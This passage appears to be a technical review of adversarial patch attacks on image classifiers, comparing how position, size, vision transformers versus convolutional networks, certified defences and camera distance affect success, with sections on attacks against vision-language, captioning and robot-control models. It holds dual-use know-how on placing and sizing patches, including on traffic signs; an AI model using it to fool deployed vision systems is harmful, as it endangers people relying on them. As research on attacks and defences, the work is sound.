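| Success | attacker's label | any wrong label |
| Networks used to train the patch | ResNet-50 itself | AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet |
| Preferred position | most salient for the true label | most object, according to DeepLab |
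| Gain over random on ResNet-50 | 1, 6 and 8 points for easy, middling and hard labels | 7, 4 and 4 points for "Plate", "Guitar" and "Typewriter" at 50×50 |

The two studies found similar gains, so they disagree mostly about how to judge them. Fendley and colleagues compared their gain of a few points with the large differences between target labels and with how much training at the wrong positions hurts the attack, and it looked minor beside both. Kimhi and colleagues compared their 7-point gain with other ways of placing the same patch that take no extra effort, and by that standard it is worth having.

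The similar numbers probably have different causes, though. A patch trained with full access to ResNet-50 adds a great deal of evidence for its target, and hiding the true label's cues helps only on photographs where the patch nearly succeeds anyway. A patch trained on other networks adds much less. Pintor and colleagues found that on Inception v3, which was unfamiliar to their patches, the patches caused errors much more often than they produced the attacker's label. Most of PatchMap's errors on ResNet-50 are probably of this kind, where the network drops the true label without adopting the attacker's. In the score model, hiding the true label's cues can cause such errors on its own. PatchMap stores the predicted label for every position, so anyone could calculate what share of the errors were "plate" and how that share changes near the object, but Kimhi and colleagues report only the total.

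Kazoom and colleagues found a far larger effect of position. On ResNet-50, their 64×64 patch, which covers 8% of the image, caused a wrong label on 9% of photographs at random positions, 51% at the centre and almost 100% at the peak of the Grad-CAM map. The classifier's top prediction was the attacker's chosen label on 6%, 39% and 99%. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of hiding the object, because the map marks where the photograph already looks most like the target class, which needn't be on the main object. The patch was also always at that peak during training, so it wasn't trained for the random and central positions. Fendley and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch between training and testing can cut a patch's success rate by half or more, and the loss is presumably larger when the patch is fitted to a single photograph.

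The same experiment nearly supplies the missing control. With a 32×32 patch, or 2% coverage, at the centre of the image, ResNet-50 never gave the attacker's label and made an error on only 5% of photographs. The patch evidently did nothing useful for the attacker there, so it acted much like an ordinary sticker, and it hid too little of the image to change many labels. But the failure was specific to ResNet-50. On DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, a patch of the same size at the centre caused errors on 92% of photographs, nearly all of them with the attacker's label.

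## How much does the best position add to an arbitrary one?

The best position can add almost nothing to the success rate or multiply it more than tenfold, depending on how many positions work in each image. For PatchMap's "Plate" patch on ResNet-50, the best position raised success from 39% to 84%.

### A few weak spots are enough

For one image, let p be the share of permitted positions at which the patch fools the network. With random placement, the expected success rate is the average of p over all images. With worst-case placement, the success rate is the share of images where p is above zero, so an image counts as a success even if the patch works at only one position in a thousand.

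In an invented example, an evaluator tries a patch at 1,000 positions in each of 100 images.

| Images | Working positions in each | Expected successes, random position | Successes, best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 600 | 12 | 20 |
| 50 | 40 | 2 | 50 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | | 14 | 70 |

The 50 images in the middle row account for nearly all of the difference, because an exhaustive search always finds their weak spots and a random position almost always misses them.

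An attacker who can try several random positions fools more images on average than with one random position, but fewer than with the full search. If a single random position fools an image with probability p, then t independent tries fool it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t. After 33 tries, each image in the middle row has a 74% chance of being fooled, and the expected number of fooled images rises from 14 to 57. A "random placement" result is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the number of tries per image.

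### Measuring the share of positions that work

The experiment in *Minority Reports Defense* used pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST). At 28×28 pixels, these are small enough to compute a new patch at every position. Each attack targeted one of the labels with the lowest predicted probability for that picture.

| Patch | Coverage | MNIST, best position | Fashion-MNIST, best position |
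|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 2.0% | 19% | 27% |
| 5×5 | 3.2% | – | 50% |
| 6×6 | 4.6% | 45% | 60% |
| 8×8 | 8.2% | 80% | – |

These rates come from 100 MNIST images and 300 Fashion-MNIST images, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for MNIST and 6 for Fashion-MNIST.

A 6×6 patch in the best position could fool the classifier on 45% of MNIST pictures. On those pictures, an average of 41 of the 529 possible positions (23 × 23) worked, or about 8%. An attacker who must accept a random position would therefore succeed 3.5% of the time (45% × 41/529), even when fitting a new patch to each picture and position. Choosing the best position makes the success rate about 13 times as high.

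The search tried every position but stopped after at most 150 steps at each, so some positions recorded as failures might have worked with more steps. The networks were also trained on partly hidden images, which probably made them harder to fool by covering up strokes.

*Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (Wang and Wang, 2023) presents an attack designed to make patches that someone could stick on without careful aim. The attack starts from an ordinary picture, such as a logo, and limits how far each pixel may change. At each step, it searches within 10 pixels of the patch's current position for the place where the patch works worst, and improves the patch there. Most attacks that move the patch look for the place where it works best.

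The "position-irrelevance rate" is p, the attack's success rate at a random position, measured at every fifth pixel and averaged over 100 photographs. It was close to 100% on VGG-16 and about 80% on ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2. With these patches, the best position can therefore add at most about 20 percentage points.

Those rates are for a relative patch size of 0.3, and Wang and Wang don't say whether this is a share of the side, which would mean 9% coverage, or of the area. 9% seems more likely, because they report that measuring the rate took thousands of predictions per image, and a patch has about 1,000 positions on their grid at 9% coverage but only about 440 at 30%. The rate also counts errors that the networks make without any patch, which affect 5% to 10% of the full test set. Their ordinary success rate avoids this problem, because it counts a photograph only if the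 network still labels it correctly with the unaltered picture pasted in the same place.

### Moving the patch while training it

Rao and colleagues tested a search that needs less computation on 32×32-pixel images from CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and GTSRB, which has 43 kinds of German traffic signs. Their standard patch was 8×8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, and stayed outside the protected centre. They compared a fixed position three pixels from the top-left corner, random positions, and positions found by their step-by-step search from a random start.

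Each image was attacked 33 times and counted as an error if any attempt worked or if the network misclassified it before any attack. The "random" result is therefore the best of 33 random positions. The table shows these error rates for networks trained in different ways. "Searched" means the attack could move the patch in all four directions.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, searched | GTSRB, fixed | GTSRB, random | GTSRB, searched |
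|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| With noise squares | 94.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 6.7% | 69.2% | 79.9% |
| With patches at the fixed position | 63.4% | 82.1% | 85.1% | 3.0% | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| With patches at random positions | 51.0% | 60.9% | 63.3% | 3.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| With patches at searched positions | 27.9% | 39.6% | 45.1% | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

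On CIFAR-10, position makes no difference for the ordinary network because the patch succeeds wherever it is placed. Position matters a great deal on traffic signs. With the patch near the corner, the network misclassified 12.5% of the images, including the 2.7% it got wrong without a patch. With the best of 33 random positions, it misclassified 95.4%. After that many random tries, the search added only 3 more percentage points.

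The number of tries also mattered against a more robust network, the CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly placed patches. A short random-position attack caused an error rate of 18.1% with 3 tries per image and 33.0% with 30. Each try also started from new random pixels, so the extra positions may not account for the whole increase. Running 3 tries for ten times as many steps raised the error rate to 57.2%, so optimizing the pixels for longer can help more than trying more positions.

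Rao and colleagues also tested different patch sizes on the ordinary networks. Error rose with patch size and levelled off near 8×8 on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, it fell slightly at 11×11 (11.8% coverage), which they attribute to the patch having less room to move.

The true worst-case rate can't fall when the patch grows from 8×8 to 11×11. Every permitted position of the smaller patch lies inside a permitted position of the larger one, so an attacker could copy the smaller patch into the larger one and fill the rest with the image's original pixels. If the dip is more than chance, the step-by-step search must have missed 11×11 patches that would have worked.

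The lower rows of the table show how much a network's robustness depends on where the patches were during training. The traffic-sign network trained against the fixed position had an error rate of 3.0% there, but 93.9% once the attacker could move the patch. Training on squares of random noise in random places gave an error rate of 79.9%. Training on patches that moved during the attack gave 10.6%, without increasing the error on images without a patch.

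It is less clear that the search during training justifies the extra computation. Checking all four directions takes five runs of the network per step, compared with one for a stationary patch. When Rao and colleagues gave every training method the same number of runs, the CIFAR-10 network trained on random positions had a 35.7% error rate against the searching attack, compared with 56.5% for the one trained with the full search. On traffic signs, checking only one random direction per step worked best, with a 10.4% error rate compared with 20.0% for random positions.

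Training on patches also changed which positions were dangerous. In maps of where the patch ended up after 1,000 tries on an image, the patch could fool the ordinary network from nearly every position, while the networks trained on patches failed only at particular positions. Choosing a good position therefore helps an attacker more against a robust network than against a weak one.

### Searching for position and texture without the weights

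Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) searched for positions in *PatchAttack* using only the network's output scores. They built a library of 30 synthetic textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. For each photograph, a small program learned by trial and error which texture to use, which part of it to crop and where to paste the crop. If one square didn't fool the network, the program added another, up to a limit.

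They also tried the same kind of search with plain rectangles, letting the program choose their shape and position. The table gives results on ResNet-50, which labelled 72.8% of the 1,000 test photographs correctly without an attack.

| What the attack pasted | Goal | Average coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three grey rectangles | any wrong label | 6.6% | accuracy falls to 0% |
| Up to 8 textured squares of 2% each | any wrong label | 3.1% | accuracy falls to 0.3% |
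| Three coloured rectangles | chosen label | 18.5% | 25.9% success |
| Up to 10 textured squares of 2% each | chosen label | 7.8% | 97.6% success |
| Up to 10 textured squares of 4% each | chosen label | 10.0% | 99.7% success |
| Up to 10 textured squares of 10% each | chosen label | 15.4% | 100% success |

The attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so the coverage counted in the untargeted average ranges from 2% for an easy photograph to as much as 16% for a hard one. A success rate of over 99% at about 3% average coverage therefore does not mean that a single patch covering 3% of the image would fool the classifier on 99% of photographs.

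The grey rectangles provide a control that PatchMap lacks, because they cover part of the image without adding an adversarial pattern. With about 9,700 tries per photograph, they fooled ResNet-50 on every one. Much of the success that other studies report for the best position may therefore come from covering the right part of the object. We can't tell how much from this comparison, because the rectangles were larger than most of PatchMap's patches and could take any shape. Plain colours did badly when the attacker wanted a particular label, as the score model predicts.

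A network trained to resist faint, image-wide noise was even easier to fool with plain colours. Yang and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 61.6% to zero with coloured rectangles that covered 0.48% of the image on average.

### What a defender can guarantee

A failed attack doesn't prove that no patch would work, because a better search might find one. A certified defence provides a proof, for particular images, that no patch up to a given size can change the output, whatever its pixels or position. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest known attack.

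*PatchCleanser* hides parts of the image with a set of square masks, spaced so that at least one of them completely covers the patch wherever it is. The defence classifies a copy of the image under each mask. If all the copies get the same label, it outputs that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that produced a minority label, adds each of the other masks in turn, and accepts the minority label only if it stays the same each time. If it accepts no minority label, it outputs the majority label.

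The proof requires the network to label the unpatched image correctly under every pair of masks. If it does and an attacker adds a patch, the mask that hides the patch leaves only clean pixels, so that copy gets the right label, and adding a second mask doesn't change it. A mask that leaves the patch visible may produce a wrong label, but the label becomes correct when the defence adds the mask that hides the patch. A wrong label therefore can't pass the second round, and the right label either passes it or was already the majority.

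The size of the masks follows from the patch size that the defender assumes. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each side, the spacing s and mask width m are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image with six masks per side, s is 33 and m is 64, so a mask four times the patch's area is needed to guarantee that one of them hides it. The table applies the formulas to other sizes and gives the certified accuracy that *PatchCleanser* reports for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

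| Patch width | Patch coverage | Mask width | Most that two masks hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 pixels | 1% | 56 pixels | 12.5% | 66.4% |
| 32 pixels | 2% | 64 pixels | 16% | 62.1% |
| 39 pixels | 3% | 69 pixels | 19% | 59.0% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 90 pixels | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 130 pixels | 65% | 20.5% |

Accuracy on unpatched photographs stays above 80% at all these sizes. Certified accuracy falls much faster as the patch grows because the network has to recognize the object under the worst pair of masks, which at the largest size can hide about two thirds of the picture. Overestimating the patch size lowers certified accuracy somewhat, but underestimating it removes the guarantee because part of the patch may stick out from every mask.

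The same coverage is also harder to defend against when the attacker can split it into several patches. On 500 photographs, the defence's certified accuracy was 63.2% against one square covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two squares covering 1% each. Certified accuracy against a 1% patch fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area. The single-patch guarantee does not apply to attacks like that of Yang and colleagues, which uses up to ten squares.

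### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* reports certified accuracies of 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% against 1%, 2% and 3% patches on ImageNet, 11 to 15 points higher than *PatchCleanser*'s. It uses one round of smaller masks, 48 pixels wide for a 2% patch, which overlap so that exactly six of them hide the patch wherever it is placed. If the masked copies of the image get different labels, the defence outputs the label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if none does.

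This rule seems to leave a gap, because a mask that hides all but a thin strip of the patch may also restore the right label. The right label then appears more than six times, and the defence may fall back on the majority label, which the attacker can control. In the tests for *PatchCleanser*, a defence that only had to detect an attack, without recovering the label, certified 74.3% at 2% coverage, close to the 75.5% for *CertMask*. The higher figures for *CertMask* may reflect an easier condition. *CertMask* isn't necessarily faster for using a single round either, since its own formula requires 1,176 masks for a 2% patch, while 36 masks make only 666 different pairs.

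In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), three defences each retained about 95% of their certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the patch grew from 16 to 32 pixels wide. At 112 pixels, a defence called HiCert retained 62.7%, and the other two retained 50.5% and 44.8%. Larger masks change the label on more images, and HiCert can certify some images whose masked copies receive different labels.

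*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee, that the true label stays among the network's k most likely labels. For one example image, the guarantee held with k = 1 for a 16-pixel patch, k = 4 for 48 pixels and k = 11 for 80 pixels. Two earlier methods had zero certified accuracy against a 96-pixel patch, which covers 18% of the image. This is because they choose the label by a vote among 224 partial views of the image, and a patch that wide can affect 114 of them, more than half.

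A certificate for a clean test image also gives no guarantee about a particular photograph that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify such photographs. *PatchCleanser* certified none of them at a patch size of 16 pixels, which is unsurprising because it was designed to estimate robustness from clean, labelled images.

Traffic signs are a hard case for certification because a small symbol in the middle determines the label. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma et al., 2026) applied *PatchCleanser* to GTSRB with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, *PatchCleanser* certified only 4.8% of the signs. When the same signs were each attacked with a patch at one random position, the defended network still classified 74.6% correctly. The real worst-case accuracy could be anywhere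 between the two figures.

The cause was the position of the masks. On a smaller network, a single mask near the border caused about 3% errors, but one over the centre caused 50% to 59%, because the network can't distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign when the digits are hidden. Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, choosing central masks more often. This raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% and lowered the defended network's accuracy on clean signs from 96.1% to 93.7%.

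## Do vision transformers and convolutional networks respond differently to size and position?

Vision transformers and convolutional networks respond differently, most clearly when the patch is tiny. Changing one 16×16-pixel square of a photograph, half a percent of its area, fools a vision transformer about twice as often as a comparable convolutional network. The convolutional network is most vulnerable near the centre of the image. The transformer is almost equally vulnerable everywhere, but only if the patch lines up with the grid the model uses to divide the image.

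A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters over the image and combines their responses, layer by layer, into features that cover larger and larger regions. A vision transformer first cuts the image into squares, usually 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224 image gives 196 squares. It turns each square into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a "class token" that gathers information for predicting the label. In every layer, each token becomes a weighted average of all the tokens, however far apart their squares are. The network computes these weights, called attention, from the tokens.

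### One square out of 196

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, paired transformers with convolutional networks and trained both with the same recipe, because training alone can change how easily a patch fools a network. DeiT-small and ResNet-50 are similar in size and reach 79.9% and 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet. DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 reach 72.2% and 69.4%, although ResNet-18 has more than twice as many weights.

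The attack resembled LaVAN's image-specific attack but counted any wrong label as a success. It had full access to the network and ran for up to 10,000 steps per patch. Each patch exactly filled one square of the transformer's grid. The table gives untargeted success rates on photographs that both networks in a pair had labelled correctly.

| Squares attacked | Coverage | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
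|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |

One square fools DeiT-small about as often as two squares fool ResNet-50, so an attacker needs roughly half the area against DeiT-small. By 2% coverage, most of the difference is gone because both attack success rates are near their maximum. When the attacker wants a particular label, the gap is smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. One square succeeded in these targeted attacks on 24.9% of images with DeiT-small and 7.4% with ResNet-50, a ratio of about 3.4.

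The ranking reverses when the damage is not adversarial. Gu and colleagues applied 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen squares. With 32 squares corrupted, or 16% of the image, ResNet-50 misclassified 3.7% of photographs and DeiT-small 1.8%. With 96 squares, about half the image, they misclassified 18.2% and 7.4%. These tests also serve as a rough control. Corrupting 16% of the image hardly affects either network, so almost all of the 61.5% at half a percent coverage must come from the adversarial pattern.

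### How one square takes over

The weight that token i gives to token j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Zᵢₖ)

Here Zᵢⱼ is a score for how well the two tokens match, and the sum runs over all tokens. For example, if all 197 tokens, including the class token, have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.5%. If an attacker then raises one token's score by 8 points, its weight becomes 94%, leaving 6% for all the others combined. A convolutional network's filter weights are the same for every image, so a patch cannot reduce the weights on a filter's other inputs in this way.

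Several results from Gu and colleagues support this explanation. Dividing all the scores by a number larger than 1 before computing the weights made transformers harder to fool and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images. In the example, dividing by 2 would cut the patch's weight from 94% to 22%. Mixer, a network that cuts the image into squares but mixes them without attention, mislabeled 31% of images, about the same as ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, was also about as hard to fool as the convolutional networks.

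The explanation also bears on the dispute over whether a patch works by being salient. Gu and colleagues measured how often the largest value of the gradient for the true label fell inside a 16×16 patch. It did so in 0.17% of cases on ResNet-50 and 8.3% on DeiT-small, compared with 0.5% for a randomly chosen pixel. Karmon and colleagues' finding that little of the gradient falls on the patch therefore holds for ResNet-50 but not for the transformer.

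Ordinary attacks can make transformers look stronger than they are. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found that the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the tokens' contents. An attack that follows the gradient therefore does little to redirect attention. They added a term that directly raises the attention scores of the patch's token. With a 16×16 patch in the top-left corner, the ordinary attack cut the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B from 85.0% to 13.5%, and adding the new term cut it to 2.6%. A better update rule without the new term cut it to 3.1%, so poor optimization, as well as attention, accounts for some of the gap.

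### The centre of the frame

Gu and colleagues mapped attack success at each of the 196 squares. Success was highest around the centre on the ResNets but nearly even across the squares on the DeiTs.

ImageNet photographs usually show the main object near the centre, so the ResNet's vulnerability there could come from either the object or the position itself. Gu and colleagues tested this with one set of images that had the object in a corner and another that had it exactly in the middle. The ResNet was still most vulnerable at the centre when the object was in a corner, and the DeiT was still vulnerable everywhere when the object was in the middle. Both patterns therefore depend more on the network's design than on the content of the photograph, at least for patches this small, which can't hide much of an object.

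Central pixels appear to affect more of a ResNet's internal responses. If a 3×3 filter is centred on every pixel in turn, with padding around the border, it covers an interior pixel nine times but a corner pixel only four times. Later layers add to the difference because the image border cuts off part of the region that an edge pixel could influence. A transformer, by contrast, includes every square of the image in the same average.

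Lovisotto and colleagues found the same contrast when they moved a patch from the corner to the centre. ResNet-50's accuracy under attack fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while ViT-B's fell from 3.1% to 2.4%. DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-small, was slightly harder to fool with the patch at the centre, as its accuracy rose from 16.8% to 20.9%.

Patch position can determine whether convolutional networks or vision transformers look weaker. Under the simplest attack tested, a corner patch left ResNet-50 with 55.1% accuracy and DeiT-B with 36.0%. A centre patch left ResNet-50 with 41.5% and DeiT-B with 44.2%.

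Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, measured how much an attacker gains by choosing which square of an image to attack. They attacked one square in each of 2,500 photographs, choosing it at random, by gradient size, or, for transformers, by how much attention it received from the other tokens. The table gives accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Network | Random square | Largest gradient | Most attention |
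|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.4% | 12.7% | – |
| ResNet-50 | 31.6% | 24.0% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 32.1% | 22.6% | – |
| DeiT-tiny | 5.2% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| DeiT-small | 7.4% | 11.7% | 6.3% |
| DeiT-B | 24.8% | 24.7% | 22.1% |

Choosing the square improved the attack by 8 to 9 points against the ResNets and 1 to 3 points against the transformers. On DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small, choosing it by gradient worked worse than choosing it at random. Some of the benefit of placing a patch on the object in earlier studies of ResNet-50 may therefore come from the object's central position. PatchMap's smaller gain on CLIP (3 points, compared with 7 for ResNet-50) would fit this explanation, although the adversarially trained ResNet-50 also gained only 3.

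### When the patch misses the grid

The even map depends on the patch aligning with the grid. A 16×16 patch fits at 43,681 positions in a 224×224 image, and only 196 of them, about one in 220, align with the grid. At the others, the patch straddles two or four squares. Averaged over all offsets, it fills 56% of the square it covers most, and original image pixels fill the rest.

When Gu and colleagues placed patches at random positions not aligned with the transformer's input grid and optimized them there, the attack success rate on DeiT-small dropped from 61.5% to 47.9%. They report that the transformers were still easier to fool than the ResNets.

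Lovisotto and colleagues shrank the patch inside a square to measure the effect of controlling only part of the square. They kept the patch in the top-left corner of the image and included their attention term in the attack.

| Patch | Coverage | ViT-B accuracy | DeiT-B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 85.0% | 82.0% |
| 8×8 | 0.13% | 50.1% | 65.3% |
| 10×10 | 0.20% | 22.3% | 52.8% |
| 12×12 | 0.29% | 6.3% | 39.2% |
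| 14×14 | 0.39% | 1.9% | 24.2% |
| 16×16 | 0.51% | 0.1% | 13.1% |

For tiny patches, the share of a token that the attacker controls matters more than the share of the image. On a version of ViT-B that takes 384×384 images, a 16×16 patch covers just 0.17% of the image but fills a whole token, and it cut accuracy to 1.9%. The 10×10 patch in the table covers slightly more of its smaller image but does not fill a token, and it left accuracy at 22.3%.

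Alignment also determines whether a finished patch still works after being moved. LaVAN's image-specific noise stopped working after a shift of one pixel, and Gu and colleagues found the same for both transformers and convolutional networks. A patch can still work on a transformer after a shift by a whole grid square, because the transformer cuts it into the same tokens as before.

| Patch | Shift to the side | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on DeiT-small |
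|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 1 pixel | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 16×16 | 16 pixels | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| 112×112 | 4 pixels | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 112×112 | 16 pixels | 5.8% | 34.5% |
| 112×112 | 64 pixels | 6.0% | 22.0% |

After a shift, the 16×16 patch kept about a seventh of its original success rate on DeiT-small and nearly half on DeiT-tiny, where the rate fell from 63% to 29%. Gu and colleagues call the aligned patches "highly effective" after a shift, which is too strong a description of the DeiT-small result.

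In the 4-pixel row, the 112×112 patch still covered 36 whole squares despite being off the grid, but the attack failed. Each of those squares held a pattern displaced by 4 pixels, which produces different tokens from the ones the attack had optimized. Covering whole squares is therefore not enough if the patch was optimized at only one alignment.

Image-specific patches transfer poorly to other photographs in both families. A 16×16 patch fooled DeiT-small on 2.1% of other images and DeiT-tiny on 6.4%. At 112×112 pixels, a quarter of the image, the rates were only 8.1% for ResNet-50, 10.6% for ResNet-18, 13.4% for DeiT-small and 21.5% for DeiT-tiny. Much of that may be due to the patch covering part of the image. In the control by Doan and colleagues, which used different networks, covering 20% of the image with flower pictures raised the error rate by 9 points. A universal patch needs far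 less than a quarter of the image, so the image-specific patches transferred poorly because they weren't trained on other photographs.

Gu and colleagues found that patches they optimized for one image and one position looked like noise. When they varied the image and position during training, as in LaVAN's universal attack, parts of the target object appeared in the patches for both ResNet and DeiT.

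### Universal patches for transformers

An attacker can't align a printed sticker with a 16-pixel grid, so a practical patch has to work at any offset. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained a patch by pasting it at a new random position in each image. The method trains a small network to turn random numbers into a patch, rather than adjusting the pixels directly, and keeps the attacked transformer's weights fixed. Shao doesn't report the same training without this extra network, so the random positions may be the main reason the patch works.

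The table gives targeted success at random positions. The third column, which applies to the two ViT networks, gives the number of whole 16×16 squares inside a patch that is misaligned with the grid in both directions.

| Patch | Coverage | Whole squares inside | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 4.6% | 4 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64×64 | 8.2% | 9 | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
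| 80×80 | 12.8% | 16 | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

Shao describes the largest patch as about 10% of the image, but it is nearly 13%. Linear interpolation between the two larger sizes gives ViT-B/16 about 80% success at 10% coverage. This is not far from the 90% on the 2017 curve for convolutional networks, where the patch also had to work at many sizes. Transformers are extremely sensitive to patches covering half a percent of the image, but this evidently helps the attacker little once a patch must work on any photograph, at any offset, and produce one chosen label.

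Swin was as hard to fool as a convolutional network when Gu and colleagues attacked a single square, but it was by far the easiest to fool of Shao's three networks. Its small attention windows should stop one token from dominating the image, but they offer less protection against a patch that spans many tokens. Swin also starts from 4×4 squares, and a 48×48 patch contains at least 121 whole ones wherever it lies, so alignment hardly matters. Shao offers another explanation, that Swin relies more on low-level detail.

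### Scattered and faint changes

The transformer is the weaker network only when the attacker can rewrite a whole square. Fu and colleagues fixed the number of pixels an attacker could change and varied how many squares those pixels could be in. When the attacker changed 0.5% of the pixels, all in one square, accuracy fell to 7.9% for DeiT-small and 24.0% for ResNet-50. When the attacker could spread the same number of pixels freely over the image, accuracy fell to 3.6% for DeiT-small and 0.2% for ResNet-50. At 0.05% of the pixels, or about 25, ResNet-50 was the weaker network however the attacker arranged them.

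Limiting how far each pixel may change has a similar effect. When the attacker could change each colour value in one square by at most 8 out of 255, Fu and colleagues measured 66.8% accuracy for DeiT-small and 51.2% for ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues set the same limit and got the opposite ranking, with attacks succeeding on 4.1% of images for DeiT-small and 2.9% for ResNet-50.

Training probably explains part of this disagreement. Fu and colleagues used the officially released networks, which had been trained in different ways, while Gu and colleagues trained all of theirs the same way. In a side experiment on CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues raised the success rate of a patch attack on ResNet-18 from 51% to 71% just by adding a second normalization technique to the training. Results also vary among transformers. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches that make a classifier miss a person,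 and their success rate ranged from 40% to over 99% depending on how the transformer was pre-trained.

### Models that combine images and text

Recent tests on models that take images and produce text are harder to compare, because their outputs are not labels from a fixed list. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, attacked four such models using only their text answers. Their attack blanks out one square of the image at a time, records how much the answer changes, and then alters up to four squares, starting with the most sensitive. It can change each colour value by at most 16 out of 255, so it modifies the squares rather than replacing them.

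The measure is the similarity between the model's answer and a target text, with a maximum of 1. For BLIP-2 on a classification task, the similarity was 0.41 without an attack. Four squares covering 16% of the image in total raised it to 0.88, and four smaller ones covering 4.9% raised it to 0.85. With medium-sized squares covering 8.2% in total, choosing the most sensitive positions gave 0.86 and choosing positions at random gave 0.71. Position therefore mattered far more than size, unlike in the tests on DeiT. This may be because the changes were faint, and a square that can't take over the model's attention has to alter something the model already relies on.

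*CaptionFool* (2026) tested a universal attack on an image-captioning transformer. Changing 7 of the 577 tokens the paper counts, or 1.2% of the image, reliably made the model produce the attacker's caption, and changing 5 worked well. An attack that scattered its changes across the image had to alter 25% to 35% of the pixels for similar success. The test set had only 50 images, but the result is consistent with Fu and colleagues' conclusion that changing full squares is the efficient way to attack a transformer.

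Patch size matters more when the patch has to fool a model it was not trained on. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) trained a patch on one model and tested it on a related model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The robot completed 80% of its tasks when the patch covered 3% of the image, 62% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 21% at 10%.

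## How do distance, viewing angle and other objects in the scene change the result?

An attacker who prints a patch chooses its physical size, but the camera's distance and angle determine how much of the image it covers. Coverage falls with the square of the distance, so a patch that covers 10% of the image from half a metre away covers about 0.6% from 2 metres. Other objects also matter because a classifier gives each image one label, and the patch has to outscore everything else in view to determine that label. Researchers have measured the effects of distance and angle, but there seems to be no controlled measurement of how other objects affect a patch attack on a classifier.

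### From centimetres to coverage

At distance d, a camera with a square image and an angle of view θ sees a square area of side 2d × tan(θ/2). A flat patch of area A, turned away from the camera by an angle ψ, covers roughly this share of the image:

c = A × cos ψ / (4d² × tan²(θ/2))

A camera with a 60-degree field of view captures a square area 1.15 times as wide as the camera's distance from the scene. A disc facing the camera from half a metre away must be 20.6 cm wide to cover 10% of the image. The table shows how that disc's coverage changes as the camera moves back.

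| Distance | Width of the visible scene | Coverage of the 21 cm disc | Disc needed for 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.58 m | 10% | 21 cm |
| 1 m | 1.15 m | 2.5% | 41 cm |
| 2 m | 2.31 m | 0.6% | 82 cm |
| 4 m | 4.62 m | 0.16% | 1.65 m |

At 2 metres, the attacker needs a poster-sized patch rather than a sticker. The attacks that worked well at around half a percent coverage used patches fitted to one photograph and one position, which isn't possible for a sticker in front of a moving camera. A wider lens makes the attack even harder, since a 90-degree view cuts coverage at any distance to a third of the values in the table.

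Turning the patch by 60 degrees halves its coverage, and turning it by 70 degrees cuts it to about a third. The cosine rule is approximate because the near edge of a turned patch looks larger than the far edge. For the 21 cm disc at half a metre, turned by 60 degrees, the rule gives 5% coverage and the exact figure is about 5.2%.

Some digital experiments use patch size as a substitute for distance. *TPatch* (2024), which tests a patch that takes effect only when a certain blur appears in the camera image, reports that very small patches hardly ever worked on ResNet-50 and that success approached 100% at 64×64 pixels. In a 224-pixel image from a camera with a 60-degree view, a 33 cm square is about 64 pixels wide from 1 metre away and 32 pixels wide from 2 metres.

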